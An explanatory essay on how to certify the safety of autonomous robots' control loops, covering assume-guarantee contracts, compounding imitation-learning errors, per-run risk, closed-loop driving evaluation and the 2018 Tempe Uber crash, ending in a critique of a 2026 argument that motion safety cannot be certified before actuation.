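# Certifying the functional layer of autonomous systems: safety guarantees for control loops whose trajectories are not yet known

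## What is the functional layer, and what would it mean to certify it?

The functional layer of an autonomous robot, car or aircraft is the part that turns sensor readings into motion. It runs a control loop in which it measures, chooses a command, acts on it and measures again, usually many times a second. Certifying this layer means issuing a checkable claim, with stated assumptions, that the machine meets a safety requirement either always or with at least a given probability. A hospital or transport authority would like this claim before the machine starts to move, but whether the machine acts safely depends on the path that it and its surroundings will take, which is not yet known.

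### The control loop

A care robot drives along a corridor towards a resident at 1.0 m/s, a slow walking pace. Every 0.1 s it takes a measurement, picks an acceleration and applies it until the next measurement. It can brake at up to 1 m/s² and accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s².

Åström and Murray, in their textbook on feedback, use *state* for the variables that hold everything about a system's past that matters for predicting its future. If all the motion in the corridor happens along one line, the state is four numbers: the positions and speeds of the robot and the resident. The robot cannot observe these numbers directly. It has a noisy *measurement*, such as a laser range and a count of wheel turns. The *controller* is the rule that maps measurements to *commands* (the textbook calls it a control law, and machine learning researchers call it a policy). A *disturbance* is anything else that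 changes the state, such as a slope or a slippery patch of floor.

The textbook writes such a system as $dx/dt = f(x,u)$ and $y = h(x,u)$, with $x$ for the state, $u$ for the command and $y$ for the measurement. For a loop that acts in ticks, with the disturbance $d$ and the noise $n$ written out, a simple version is

$$x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k, d_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k) + n_k, \qquad u_k = \pi(y_k),$$

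where $\pi$ is the controller. (Real controllers usually keep some memory of past measurements as well.) Start from one $x_0$, feed in one particular sequence of disturbances and noise, and the equations give one sequence of states and commands. That sequence is the *trajectory*. Change the disturbance at tick 3 and everything from tick 4 on may come out differently, including what the robot measures and therefore what it does.

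Åström and Murray use the planets as an example of a system whose current positions and velocities determine its later motion. The resident's position and speed, by contrast, do not determine whether she will stop, turn round or step forward, so the model has to treat her next move as a disturbance. That disturbance may respond to the robot, since people slow down or hurry when a machine comes towards them. Åström and Murray warn that simple cause-and-effect reasoning runs into difficulty in a closed loop, because each side influences the other, and that one has to analyse the system as a whole.

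An open-loop robot, which replays a fixed list of commands, would be much easier to predict, but it would hit anyone in its path. A control loop is useful because its commands depend on measurements, which is also why no one can write the commands down in advance.

In the corridor, the robot covers about 10 cm in each 0.1 s tick, and one command can lower its speed by at most 0.1 m/s or raise it by at most 0.05 m/s. A full stop takes ten consecutive ticks of full braking. A single command can therefore rarely be called safe or unsafe on its own, so safety has to be a property of the run.

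Learned components can enter this loop at several places. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety for learned systems with physical bodies, lists perception, prediction, planning and motion control among the functions of a driving system's decision software. In the corridor, one neural network might find the resident in the camera image, another might estimate where she will be one second later, a planner might choose a path, and a trained policy might choose the acceleration. A vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs actions, can merge most of these steps into one network.

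Feng and colleagues also observe that a perception model that is harmless on its own can be hazardous once it drives actuators, because physical motion can amplify an error before anything corrects it. A detector that loses the resident for three frames does no harm in a photo-sorting program, but a robot running it at ten frames a second and moving at 1.0 m/s travels 30 cm down the corridor without detecting the resident.

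### Two uses of the term

The older use comes from LAAS, a robotics laboratory in Toulouse. The 1998 paper *An Architecture for Autonomy* divided a robot's software into three levels. The decision level plans, and the execution level manages what the functional level runs. The functional level, the lowest of the three, is made of modules that process sensor data and control the effectors (wheels, arms, grippers).

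*A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels* (Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues, 2013) describes the functional layer of a rover named Dala. One module collects laser scans, and a second builds an obstacle map from them. A third uses the map and the rover's current position to compute a speed that steers it around the obstacles towards its target. A fourth passes that speed to the wheel controller and reports how far the wheels have turned, and a fifth uses that report to update the position. The third module then reads the new position, which closes the loop.

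They wanted developers to be able to give certification bodies guarantees about this level, for instance that a rover will not move while it is drilling, or that an arm will not open its gripper while it holds something. They argued that testing and simulation could not supply these guarantees because each run covers only a small part of the conditions the robot may meet. They proposed instead to build the constraints into a controller that enforces them while the robot runs, even if the planning software above it contains bugs. Constraints like the drilling one limit which of the robot's own actions may happen together, so enforcing them does not require predicting what a bystander will do. Another version of the work, *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robots in Human Environments*, has an example closer to the corridor, a hospital robot that must not start moving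 too fast while an elderly person is leaning on it.

The newer use has one author in common with the older one. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, write about agents that a large language model directs, and their running example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water where necessary and leave alone anyone who is resting. The language model turns the request into a plan, and the plan passes through three layers of checks:

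- The user layer compares the plan with the caregiver's intent, with policy and with ethical rules, before the robot has looked at anything. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
- The operational layer uses current sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the world as it now stands. It blocks Room 15, where a clinical procedure is going on, and allows the dimly lit corridor to Room 12 subject to a speed limit.
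- The functional layer works at the frequency of the control loop, on the motion itself. When a resident enters the corridor and the distance falls below a minimum, it holds the robot.

The 2026 paper also claims that any adequate design must contain these three stages, explicitly or implicitly, but the division is useful whether or not that is true.

The two uses overlap but treat perception differently. The LAAS functional level is a part of the software that includes perception, such as the module that builds the obstacle map. The 2026 functional layer is a checking stage that takes in the current state and a proposed command, corrects the command if necessary, and reports the remaining margin. By then, the layer above has already estimated the state of the surroundings and made its decisions about them. The difference affects where certification places an error. If the robot fails to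 see the resident, the LAAS scheme counts that as an error inside the functional level, while in the 2026 scheme much of the same error enters from outside as a false assumption.

There are other ways to divide the stack. Feng and colleagues use four layers, which they say is one decomposition among several. From bottom to top, the layers are sensors and motors, drivers and middleware, decision software, and cloud services. The corridor loop would run through the first three. All of these schemes have to accommodate the loop, and a certificate for the loop has to state which errors it covers and which it assumes will not occur.

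### Guarantees and the assumptions under them

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give definitions that make this precise for cyber-physical systems, machines in which software and physical processes form one loop. A *guarantee* is a falsifiable property of the deployed system that somebody has derived by analysis. An *assumption* is a condition that the analysis presupposes and without which the guarantee need not hold. They then separate two kinds of guarantee. An abstract guarantee $\hat G$ is about a model $m$ and the artefacts $a$ that went into the design, such as training data (they write $x$ for these, which here already stands for the state). An operational guarantee $G$ is about a real system $w$ in a real environment $e$. The assumption $A$ connects them:

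$$(m, a \models \hat G) \;\wedge\; (w, e, m, a \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G).$$

If the model has the property, and the assumption correctly ties the model to this machine in this place, then the machine has the property too. For the care robot, $m$ would state that the brakes deliver 1 m/s², and $a$ would contain the person detector's training images. $A$ would have to include that the real brakes deliver at least 1 m/s² on the real floor, and that the residents look enough like the people in those images. If a wet floor reduces braking below 1 m/s², the proof about $m$ is still valid but no longer applies to the robot.

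In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) call a mathematical proof about a robot controller a "correctness certificate". They caution that verification covers every possible execution of the model but cannot show whether the model is realistic.

Researchers state some connecting assumptions more often than others. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, most commonly of safety, from 104 papers from 2014 to 2024. Of the labels they gave the assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception combined. Assumptions about human behaviour were among the rarer types, each under 6%. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare, even in work where one would expect a network in the loop. Many of the safety guarantees held only from a declared set of starting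 states. In the corridor, such a guarantee would hold only if the robot first detects the resident from far enough away.

Some of this pattern comes from the selection of papers. Li and colleagues excluded research on human interaction with such systems, where assumptions about people are likely to appear, so the figure for human behaviour is probably too low for the field as a whole. Selection is a weaker explanation for the thin coverage of perception, because their scope clearly included sensing.

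An *assume–guarantee contract* states that a component will deliver its guarantee whenever its assumptions hold. Bensalem and colleagues give each of their layers such a contract, with a probability attached, and arrange the layers so that each one's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption. The functional layer may assume that the robot is inside its *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions for which it is certified, and that its speed is below the current limit. For the care robot, the ODD might consist of level indoor corridors with dry floors and a minimum light level. The layer guarantees that there will be no collision, that contact forces during tasks such as handing over a glass will stay below a limit, and that any violation will trigger a correction or a safe stop. These guarantees do not apply outside the ODD, however physically capable the robot is.

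The last item in that guarantee relies on a *fallback*, the behaviour that takes over when the system can no longer show that normal operation is safe. The fallback is meant to bring the system to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, low-risk state. For a slow robot in a corridor, that normally means standing still.

A certificate also has to say which causes of harm it covers. A brake may seize, or a program may crash; these are component faults, and engineers have a long tradition of dealing with them. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the tradition of *functional safety*, with standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 10218 for industrial robots, treats safety as the prevention of harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. (The shared word "functional" is a coincidence. Functional safety is not the safety of the functional layer.)

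Suppose the detector was trained on few examples of people who walk bent over a frame, and in poor light it returns "no person" for a resident who does. The network computes exactly what its weights determine and the controller responds correctly to an apparently empty corridor, so the robot hits her even though no component has failed. Adding a second copy of the network, the usual sort of remedy for random hardware failures, wouldn't help because the copy would miss her too. A certificate that covers only faults therefore doesn't cover the considerable harm a learned loop can do while working as designed.

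### What counts as safe in the corridor

"No collision occurs" sounds like the obvious requirement, and taken literally no controller can meet it, because a resident can walk into a robot that is standing still. Mitsch and colleagues deal with this by asking for which collisions the robot is to blame. Their *passive safety* requires that the robot touch nothing, fixed or moving, while the robot itself is in motion. If $g(t)$ is the gap to the resident and $v(t)$ the speed of the robot, a run is safe in this sense when

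$$\text{at every time } t:\quad g(t) > 0 \ \text{ or } \ v(t) = 0.$$

This is the meaning of "safe" for the care robot. It is attractive because it requires very little of other people. In the model of Mitsch and colleagues, a moving obstacle may move in any way up to a known maximum speed, and it need not slow down for the robot. The weakness, as they point out, is that a passively safe robot may stop where somebody can no longer avoid running into it. They also define a stricter version, passive friendly safety, in which the robot leaves others enough room to avoid the collision. That version needs further assumptions about how hard the others can brake and how quickly they react.

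Even the modest requirement depends on a trajectory that is not yet known. Suppose the resident is standing still, 1.2 m from the robot. The robot keeps its speed of 1.0 m/s for one more tick and then brakes as hard as it can. If she stays where she is, the robot stops safely, 0.6 m in front of her. If she immediately walks towards it at 1.0 m/s (ignoring the time she takes to reach that speed), they collide about 0.6 s after braking begins, with the robot still moving at roughly 0.4 m/s. The starting state and every command are the same in both runs. Braking one tick earlier would not prevent the collision in the second run, but it would reduce the robot's speed at contact to a little under 0.3 m/s.

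So at 1.2 m the outcome already depends on her. The robot could have avoided this by slowing down earlier, at a larger gap. The size of that gap depends on how fast we assume she can walk.

"No contact while moving, during this run" is a *trajectory-indexed event*, one whose truth depends on the trajectory as it unfolds. The issuer of a *pre-actuation certificate* fixes it before the actuators move, using only what is known by then. For the care robot, the issuer can use the strength of the brakes, the length of a tick, the detector's record on test images and an assumed upper limit on walking speed. The issuer cannot know whether the resident will step forward, which was the only difference between the two runs above.

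## How does certifying a feedback controller differ from certifying a single decision?

Suppose a care home buys a program that sorts photographs by whether a resident appears in them. An assessor can certify it by running it on a few thousand photographs from the source the home will use, counting the wrong answers and reporting an error rate with a margin of uncertainty. The rate applies to next month's photographs because they come from the same source and a wrong answer about one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

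In the corridor neither reason holds, because each command affects what the robot measures next and how the resident reacts.

### Mistakes that change the next input

The consequences are easiest to work out for *imitation learning*, in which a controller learns from recordings of an expert. Suppose a skilled operator drives the care robot by remote control, and engineers train a network to reproduce the operator's command in each recorded situation. This plain form of imitation learning, called *behaviour cloning*, treats the operator's commands as the right answers. In the states the operator visited, the network gets the command wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. How many bad steps should one expect in a run of $T$ steps?

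For unrelated photographs the answer would be $T\varepsilon$. For a loop, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound that grows with the square of $T$. Until the network makes its first mistake, the robot is in exactly the states the operator would have reached. The chance that the first mistake falls at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the network's error rate on the operator's states at that step. After the mistake the robot may be somewhere the operator never went. The recordings contain nothing about such places, so in the worst case every step from then on is bad. If each bad step costs 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$, then

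$$\text{expected extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon .$$

A one-minute run of the corridor loop has 600 steps. With an error rate of one in 10,000, $T\varepsilon$ is 0.06 bad steps per run. If the error rate is the same at every step, the first sum is about 18, because roughly 6% of runs contain a mistake and on average 300 steps remain after it. The full $T^2\varepsilon$, which is 36, applies when all the mistakes happen at the start.

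Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the cost does grow this way in some problems, so no better general bound exists. They also propose a remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). Engineers first train a policy on the expert's recordings. They then let the policy drive, collect the states it gets into, and ask the expert for the right command in each one. They add the answers to the data, train again and repeat. Over the rounds, the data come to include the situations that the policy's mistakes produce.

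If a policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ *in the states that it reaches itself*, its extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove this by repeatedly postponing the handover to the expert by one step. Each postponement adds at most $u$ times the probability that the policy and expert disagree, and there are $T$ postponements.

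The bound depends heavily on $u$. If the operator can always undo a wrong command within five bad steps, $u$ is about 5 and the bound for the one-minute run is at most 0.3. If a wrong command can send the robot over the edge of a staircase, no operator can recover from it, so $u$ is on the order of $T$ and the bound is again quadratic in $T$. The guarantee also requires a network that can match the expert in all the states collected, and a number of training rounds that grows roughly with $uT$. During training, a half-trained policy has to be allowed to drive. Ross and colleagues did this in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros., where crashes are harmless.

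### Errors that have a size

In this argument, a mistake is a wrong choice from a list. An acceleration is a continuous quantity, and a network will almost never output the operator's exact value, so $\varepsilon$ is practically 1 and the bounds are not useful. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) makes this precise with functions that a learner can approximate ever more closely from samples while still getting the exact value wrong every time. A guarantee for continuous commands has to account for how large the errors are and whether the loop shrinks or magnifies them.

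Their main result is about systems that look as easy as possible. The expert is smooth and free of noise. The dynamics are *exponentially stable*: if two runs start a distance $D$ apart and receive the same inputs, then after $t$ steps they are at most $C\rho^t D$ apart, with $\rho$ below 1. This holds both with the expert in control and with nobody in control. The learner has $n$ demonstrations but does not know the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such problems in which it is possible to get the error on the expert's own states down to some small $\epsilon_n$. Yet for any method that returns a smooth policy without memory, at least one problem in the family leads to an error in operation of the order of

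$$1.05^{\,T}\,\epsilon_n ,$$

up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, ten seconds in the corridor, $1.05^T$ is about 130.

It seems odd that a stable system can do this. The core of the construction, with its one free parameter set to 0.2, has a state of two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and two candidate machines. In the demonstrations that start near rest $p$ is always zero, so the recordings reveal how the expert responds to $q$ and nothing about how to respond to $p$. The response to $q$ is the same on both machines. Once the learner has copied it, $p$ develops as

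$$p_{k+1} = (1.2 + a)\,p_k \ \text{ on machine 1}, \qquad p_{k+1} = (a - 0.95)\,p_k \ \text{ on machine 2},$$

where $a$ is the learner's own response to $p$. For $p$ to shrink on machine 1, $a$ has to lie between −2.2 and −0.2. On machine 2 it has to lie between −0.05 and 1.95. No value satisfies both, and the data don't reveal which machine it is. The best compromise, $a = -0.125$, lets $p$ grow in size by 7.5% a step on either machine, which is about 1,400-fold in 100 steps. A small learning error elsewhere in the state space is enough to make $p$ nonzero to begin with. (With no commands at all, both machines would have settled. Machine 1 owes its stability to a coupling between $p$ and $q$, which the expert's response cancels.)

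For systems that are unstable when left alone, such as a robot balancing on two wheels, they prove a harsher bound of order $2^T\epsilon_n$, again up to a ceiling. If the state has enough dimensions, this bound holds for every method that learns only from expert recordings, including methods whose policies have memory or randomness. At ten steps a second, $2^T$ exceeds 1,000 after one second.

These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and they do not imply that a care robot's controller will behave this way. They do show that a small error on recorded data does not guarantee a small error in operation. Simchowitz and colleagues found the same problem when they trained real networks on their stable construction. Over a single training run, the error on held-out expert data kept falling while the controller's performance in operation got worse. Random commands did better than every learned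 policy they tried. An assessor who saw only the held-out error would have preferred the later, worse controller.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways to limit this problem, both already used in robotics laboratories. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy outputs several commands at once and the robot carries them all out before consulting the policy again. If the system is stable without control, long enough chunks keep the error of the whole run within a constant multiple of the error on expert data, however long the run. Predicting eight commands but replanning after the first gives no such protection, because it keeps the frequent learned feedback that destabilised the system.

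This remedy has a drawback for machines that work around people. With a chunk of eight commands at ten ticks a second, the care robot would travel 80 cm before a new measurement of the resident could affect the policy's commands. A faster system would have to monitor her in the meantime.

Chunking does not help in general when the system is unstable by itself. For such systems, Zhang and colleagues use *noise injection*, in which engineers slightly disturb the expert's commands as the machine executes them but record the commands the expert intended. The recordings then contain small departures from the normal path and the expert's corrections, which provide the information about $a$ that was missing above. Only some of the demonstrations should have noise, because it shifts the trajectories. In simulated running and walking tasks, noise injection did about as well as methods that consult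 the expert repeatedly. *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (2026) uses a similar method for two standard balancing problems, adding random disturbances to the state while the expert stabilises the system.

The safety of a learned policy also depends on the controller beneath it. Many robot policies output a target position, and a simple tracking loop moves the joint there with a set stiffness and damping. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, derives failure bounds in which those settings multiply the policy's error. Soft, heavily damped settings give the tightest bound and stiff, lightly damped ones the loosest, so validation error alone can rank two configurations in the wrong order. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies policies that round their commands to a finite set, and finds that deviations can accumulate without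 limit if the underlying system is not stable enough. A certificate for a learned policy therefore has to specify the tracking loop used in testing, because stiffening a joint during maintenance may invalidate the evidence even if the network is unchanged.

### When feedback corrects mistakes

So far the loop has only made things worse, which is unfair to feedback. Suppose that the care robot should keep to the middle of the corridor, and that a worn wheel pushes it 1 cm to the left at every tick. A robot replaying a fixed list of commands would be 6 m off after a minute, or rather it would have hit the wall long before. A controller that removes a tenth of the offset at each tick gives

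$$e_{k+1} = 0.9\,e_k + 1\ \text{cm},$$

and starting from the middle, the offset $e$ approaches 10 cm and never exceeds it. Now let the wheel be sound and the controller itself be wrong by up to 1 cm of movement per tick. The bound is the same. A one-shot test that allowed only half a centimetre of error could fail this controller at all 600 ticks of a run in which the robot never strays more than 10 cm.

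Simchowitz and colleagues have a general version. If the loop *with the learned policy in it* is exponentially stable, and the policy's output changes at most $L$ times as fast as its input, then the extra cost of a run is at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2+L)$$

times the sum of the errors on the expert's states. For $C=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and $L=1$ the factor is 30, whether the run lasts a minute or a day.

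An expert's loop can be stable when the learned loop is not, as with the two machines above. Someone who does not know the dynamics cannot tell from the recordings whether the learned loop is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues note that if the dynamics are known, one can restrict the search to policies that stabilise the system and so avoid compounding errors altogether. A certificate can therefore benefit from feedback, but mostly when it rests on knowledge of the machine as well as data about the policy.

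Stability also only limits how far the robot strays from the centre line. A limit of 10 cm prevents contact with the walls in a corridor with 30 cm to spare on each side, but not in one with 5 cm. There the robot could hit a wall, and returning to the centre line afterwards would not undo the contact.

### From risk per step to risk per run

A requirement such as "no contact while moving" fails if it fails at any step, so small chances add up. At ten steps a second an hour has 36,000 steps. If each step has an independent chance of failure of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in the hour is

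$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{36{,}000} \approx 3.5\%.$$

In this loop, a component that fails once in a million uses has a 25% chance of failing at least once during an eight-hour shift, even though that failure rate would be excellent in a photo-sorting program.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the same formula to software agents, with a *gate* that inspects each proposed action and blocks it if it seems to break a rule. If a share $q$ of the proposals are violations and the gate misses a violation with probability $\beta$, the risk over $H$ steps is $1-(1-q\beta)^H$. In the corridor, a risk of one in a million per step could mean that a resident is in the way at one step in 100 and the detector misses her one time in 10,000.

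Ray limits the formula to independent steps, but the steps of a control loop are rarely independent. Whether or not they are, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances of failure at each step, here 3.6%. It can be much lower if failures cluster. For example, if the detector's misses always come in bursts of 30 frames and the long-run share of missed frames stays the same, there are a thirtieth as many bursts as there were single misses, and the chance of a burst in an hour is about 0.12%.

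A burst of misses is much worse than a single miss, because the robot travels 3 m before the burst ends. If misses were independent, a detector that misses one image in 100 would miss 30 in a row with probability $10^{-60}$. But a detector that fails on people bent over a walking frame may miss such a resident in nearly every image of the approach. Assuming independence therefore drastically understates how often something goes wrong for long enough to matter, even though it overstates how often something goes wrong at all.

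There is a reason to expect such clusters in learned components. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a network with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same input, so its errors are systematic and only the inputs it receives are random. Two camera frames a tenth of a second apart are usually very similar, though not identical.

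Pai's problem is to turn a limit on risk into a requirement on a network. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for No Entry signs, and the system warns the crew if they are approaching one. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 m while braking, so if a sign comes into range at 85 m, the system has a little over a second to detect it. In that time the network processes twelve images, and a later step confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them. The safety assessment allows the component a failure probability of 2 in 10,000.

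To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that detecting the sign in one of the twelve images is enough. If the misses are independent, the network may miss the sign in 49% of images, because $0.49^{12}$ is about 2 in 10,000. If low sun that hides the sign in one image hides it in all twelve, the network may miss it in no more than 2 in 10,000 images. The assumption about dependence therefore changes the allowed miss rate per image by a factor of about 2,500.

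One way to avoid modelling the dependence between steps is to treat a whole run as a single trial and record only whether anything went wrong. Ray gives stepwise and whole-run versions of a statistical guarantee based on conformal prediction. The stepwise version divides the permitted risk by the number of steps, so at 36,000 steps per hour, a limit of 1% per hour becomes 2.8 in ten million per step. The whole-run version needs no such division, but the test runs must resemble future runs as wholes, and all 36,000 steps of an hour-long run count as one observation.

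### Good components in an unsafe loop

Researchers in automated driving have compared the two kinds of test directly. In *open-loop evaluation*, they feed recorded drives to a model and compare the path it outputs with the path the human driver took. The model's output does not affect the rest of the recording. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the model drives a car, normally a simulated one, and its commands determine what the cameras record next.

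Open-loop tests need few resources, are repeatable, and measure how well a model fits the recordings. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, reports that they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or recovery. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that they often penalise valid alternatives. A model that overtakes a cyclist two seconds later than the human did may be driving well, even though its path is far from the recorded one. The same survey warns that closed-loop results depend on the details of the simulator and of the controller that turns the planned path into steering.

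How far do the two disagree in practice? *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) pairs results for eight driving methods on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, with results for the same methods on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. The correlations with the closed-loop driving score were:

| Open-loop measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path | −0.36 (p = 0.43) |
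| NAVSIM's combined score for safety and progress | 0.90 (p = 0.002) |
| Progress along the route alone | 0.83 |
| Avoidance of collisions alone | 0.45 |

The paper describes distance from the human path as uncorrelated with closed-loop driving performance, which is a little too strong a claim for a sample of at most eight methods. The correlation has the sign you would expect if staying closer to the human path went with better driving, and a moderate relationship could easily go undetected in so small a sample. The combined score correlates much better with closed-loop performance, which makes it useful to developers who need a quick test, although some methods still rank differently on the two measures.

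The last row is a problem for certification. Safety authorities care most about avoiding collisions, but the collision score was a poor guide because nearly all the methods scored close to the maximum, so it could not separate the safe loops from the others. The paper suggests that small deviations grow into missed traffic signals and blocked roads, which would fit the theory above, but it also states that a correlation study cannot establish this.

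A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates how a loop can fail although its sensors work. On the evening of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car under automated control hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

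- At 5.6 seconds before the impact the radar detected her. The car was doing about 44 mph, so she was roughly 110 m away, several times the distance it needed to stop.
- Over the next few seconds the software classified her as a vehicle, as an unknown object, as a vehicle again and as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. It never classified her as a pedestrian.
- At 1.2 seconds the system determined that she was in the car's path and that it could no longer steer around her. The design then suppressed hard braking for one second, as a precaution against false alarms.
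- At 0.2 seconds the car began to slow down and sounded an alert.

The switching caused the damage because, whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. The planner needed to know that she was moving across the lanes, which a single position could not show. After each switch, the system predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or a bicycle would.

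Separate tests of the components would have missed this fault. The sensors registered an object in the right place from more than 100 m away. In a classification test, labeling a person with a bicycle as a bicycle is a fairly small error, and changing the label from "vehicle" to "bicycle" even counts as an improvement. In this loop, however, that change made the system discard the pedestrian's tracking history again. To find the fault, a tester would have had to follow one object through a sequence of changing labels and look at what the planner did with it.

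The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the safety operator, who had been looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's management of risk. But Uber had put her in the car because it knew the automation might fail, and when the automation did fail, it alerted her a fifth of a second before the impact.

### What happens after a block

Suppose the engineers have recorded thousands of hours of the real loop, with the real residents, and want to add a device that blocks unsafe commands. Ray gives a small counterexample showing that they cannot always work out from the recordings how safe the robot will be with the device in place.

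Two systems, A and B, each run for two steps. At the first step, the system proposes an action that is a violation with probability $q$. A judge always gives this action the same score, so the score carries no information. If nobody blocks the first action, the second is harmless in both systems. Recordings made without a gate therefore have identical statistics for A and B, and the judge has the same error rates on both.

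Now add a gate that must let no violation through. Since the score is useless, the gate has to block the first action every time. In system A the second action is still harmless. In system B, however, blocking the first action causes the system to propose a second one that is a violation with probability $p$. The gate can let A continue, but it has to block B again. Counting the harmless actions that each gate blocks on average, the price of perfect safety is

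$$F_A = 1-q, \qquad F_B = (1-q) + (1-p).$$

With $q=0.1$ and $p=0.5$, the prices are 0.9 and 1.4. The danger for a certifier is a gate that checks too little. An engineer who sees in the recordings that the second action is never a violation might design a gate that checks only the first. That gate is safe in system A but lets a violation through in half of all runs of system B.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the recordings from A and B follow the same distribution. Ray concludes that no method that uses only ungated recordings and the judge's scores can determine how much must be given up for safety in every such case. These recordings don't show how the system responds to being blocked. The engineer can learn this by running the system with the gate on, or from a model that includes the response. For a fully specified finite model, Ray shows that solving a linear program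 gives the best trade-off between risk and unnecessary blocking.

The example is artificial, with a useless judge and zero tolerance for risk, and the result does not indicate how large the effect would be in a given machine. The corridor has the same structure, though. Recordings made without an emergency stop show residents walking past a moving robot, but not what a resident does when the robot halts half a metre in front of her. She may wait, step around it into the path of a second robot, or take hold of it for support just before it sets off again. A safety filter, which changes or replaces unsafe commands while the robot runs, routinely produces halts like this, so evidence collected without the filter does not establish how safe the robot is with it.

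Blocking an action is also simpler for a software agent than for a vehicle. In Ray's basic model, a blocked action, such as an unsent e-mail, has no effect on the outside world. But if a gate withholds a command from a robot moving at 1.0 m/s, the robot keeps rolling. The gate must substitute another command, which is itself an action with consequences.

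## Can a certificate issued before the system moves cover events that depend on how it will move?

A certificate issued before a robot moves can cover several useful claims, but not how a run will end. Bensalem and colleagues, who put the functional layer last in their three layers of checks, are right about that limit, but they argue for a broader one. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, they argue that nobody can certify a robot's motion before the motors turn, because the facts that would settle the matter do not exist yet. Their argument would make a pre-actuation certificate for the corridor loop a contradiction in terms.

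### The argument from information

Bensalem and colleagues describe one execution by the plan, the state of the world as the robot finds it, and the trajectory of states and commands. They then list what is known at each stage:

- Before the robot has observed anything, there is the caregiver's request, the policies that apply and the caregiver's role.
- After sensing but before moving, there is also the sensor data, an estimate of the surroundings and the definition of the ODD.
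- While the control loop runs, there is also the trajectory.

A property is *measurable* with respect to one of these information sets if anyone with that information could tell whether the property holds. The argument that safe motion is not measurable before actuation uses two executions with the same plan and the same state of the world, which no one could tell apart before the robot moves. Chance events in the language model or the actuators then lead to a safe run in one case and a collision in the other. The two corridor runs that started at 1.2 m have the same structure, except that the resident's next step replaces the chance event.

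They call the next requirement the trajectory dependence of dynamical safety. They write that anyone certifying the motion in advance has only two substitutes for the missing trajectory. One is a simulation, which has all the limitations of its world model. The other is a worst-case envelope, a margin wide enough for anything that might happen, which they consider too conservative for practical use. They add that neither amounts to runtime enforcement.

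They set similar requirements for the other two layers, which put the three checks in a fixed order. The plan check must come first, for instance, because the robot often cannot undo a physical action. They base their claim that an adequate design needs all three stages on this order, and support it by examining the ways of merging two stages into one.

The merger that concerns the functional layer is their Case B. A single component decides at every tick both whether the robot is inside its ODD and which command is safe. They object that the functional layer relies on the ODD verdict as its assumption, so the verdict should hold still while the robot moves, whereas here it may change ten times a second. They also want to write the safety of the whole system as a product,

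$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \cdot p_{O|U} \cdot p_{F|OU},$$

where $p_U$ is the probability that the user layer delivers its guarantee, $p_{O|U}$ is the probability that the operational layer does so given that the user layer did, and $p_{F|OU}$ is the probability of safe motion given both. If the ODD verdict takes shape along with the trajectory, the condition in the last factor is itself a trajectory-indexed event. They call the factor "undefined as a static certification quantity" in that case.

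### From unknown to unprovable

The two executions show that the outcome of a run cannot be determined beforehand, but I don't think it follows that nobody can certify the run.

We can prove that a die will show a number below seven, and calculate the chance of a six, without knowing how it will land.

To prove that safe motion is not measurable, Bensalem and colleagues assume that a collision inside the ODD has some positive probability $\beta$. They call this a mild assumption that any realistic deployment meets. But proving that every admissible trajectory is safe means proving that $\beta$ is zero, given the assumptions of the proof, so their assumption rules out such proofs from the start. For a real robot, $\beta$ is surely positive, since brakes and detectors sometimes fail, but an engineer can still try to show that it is below one in 10,000.

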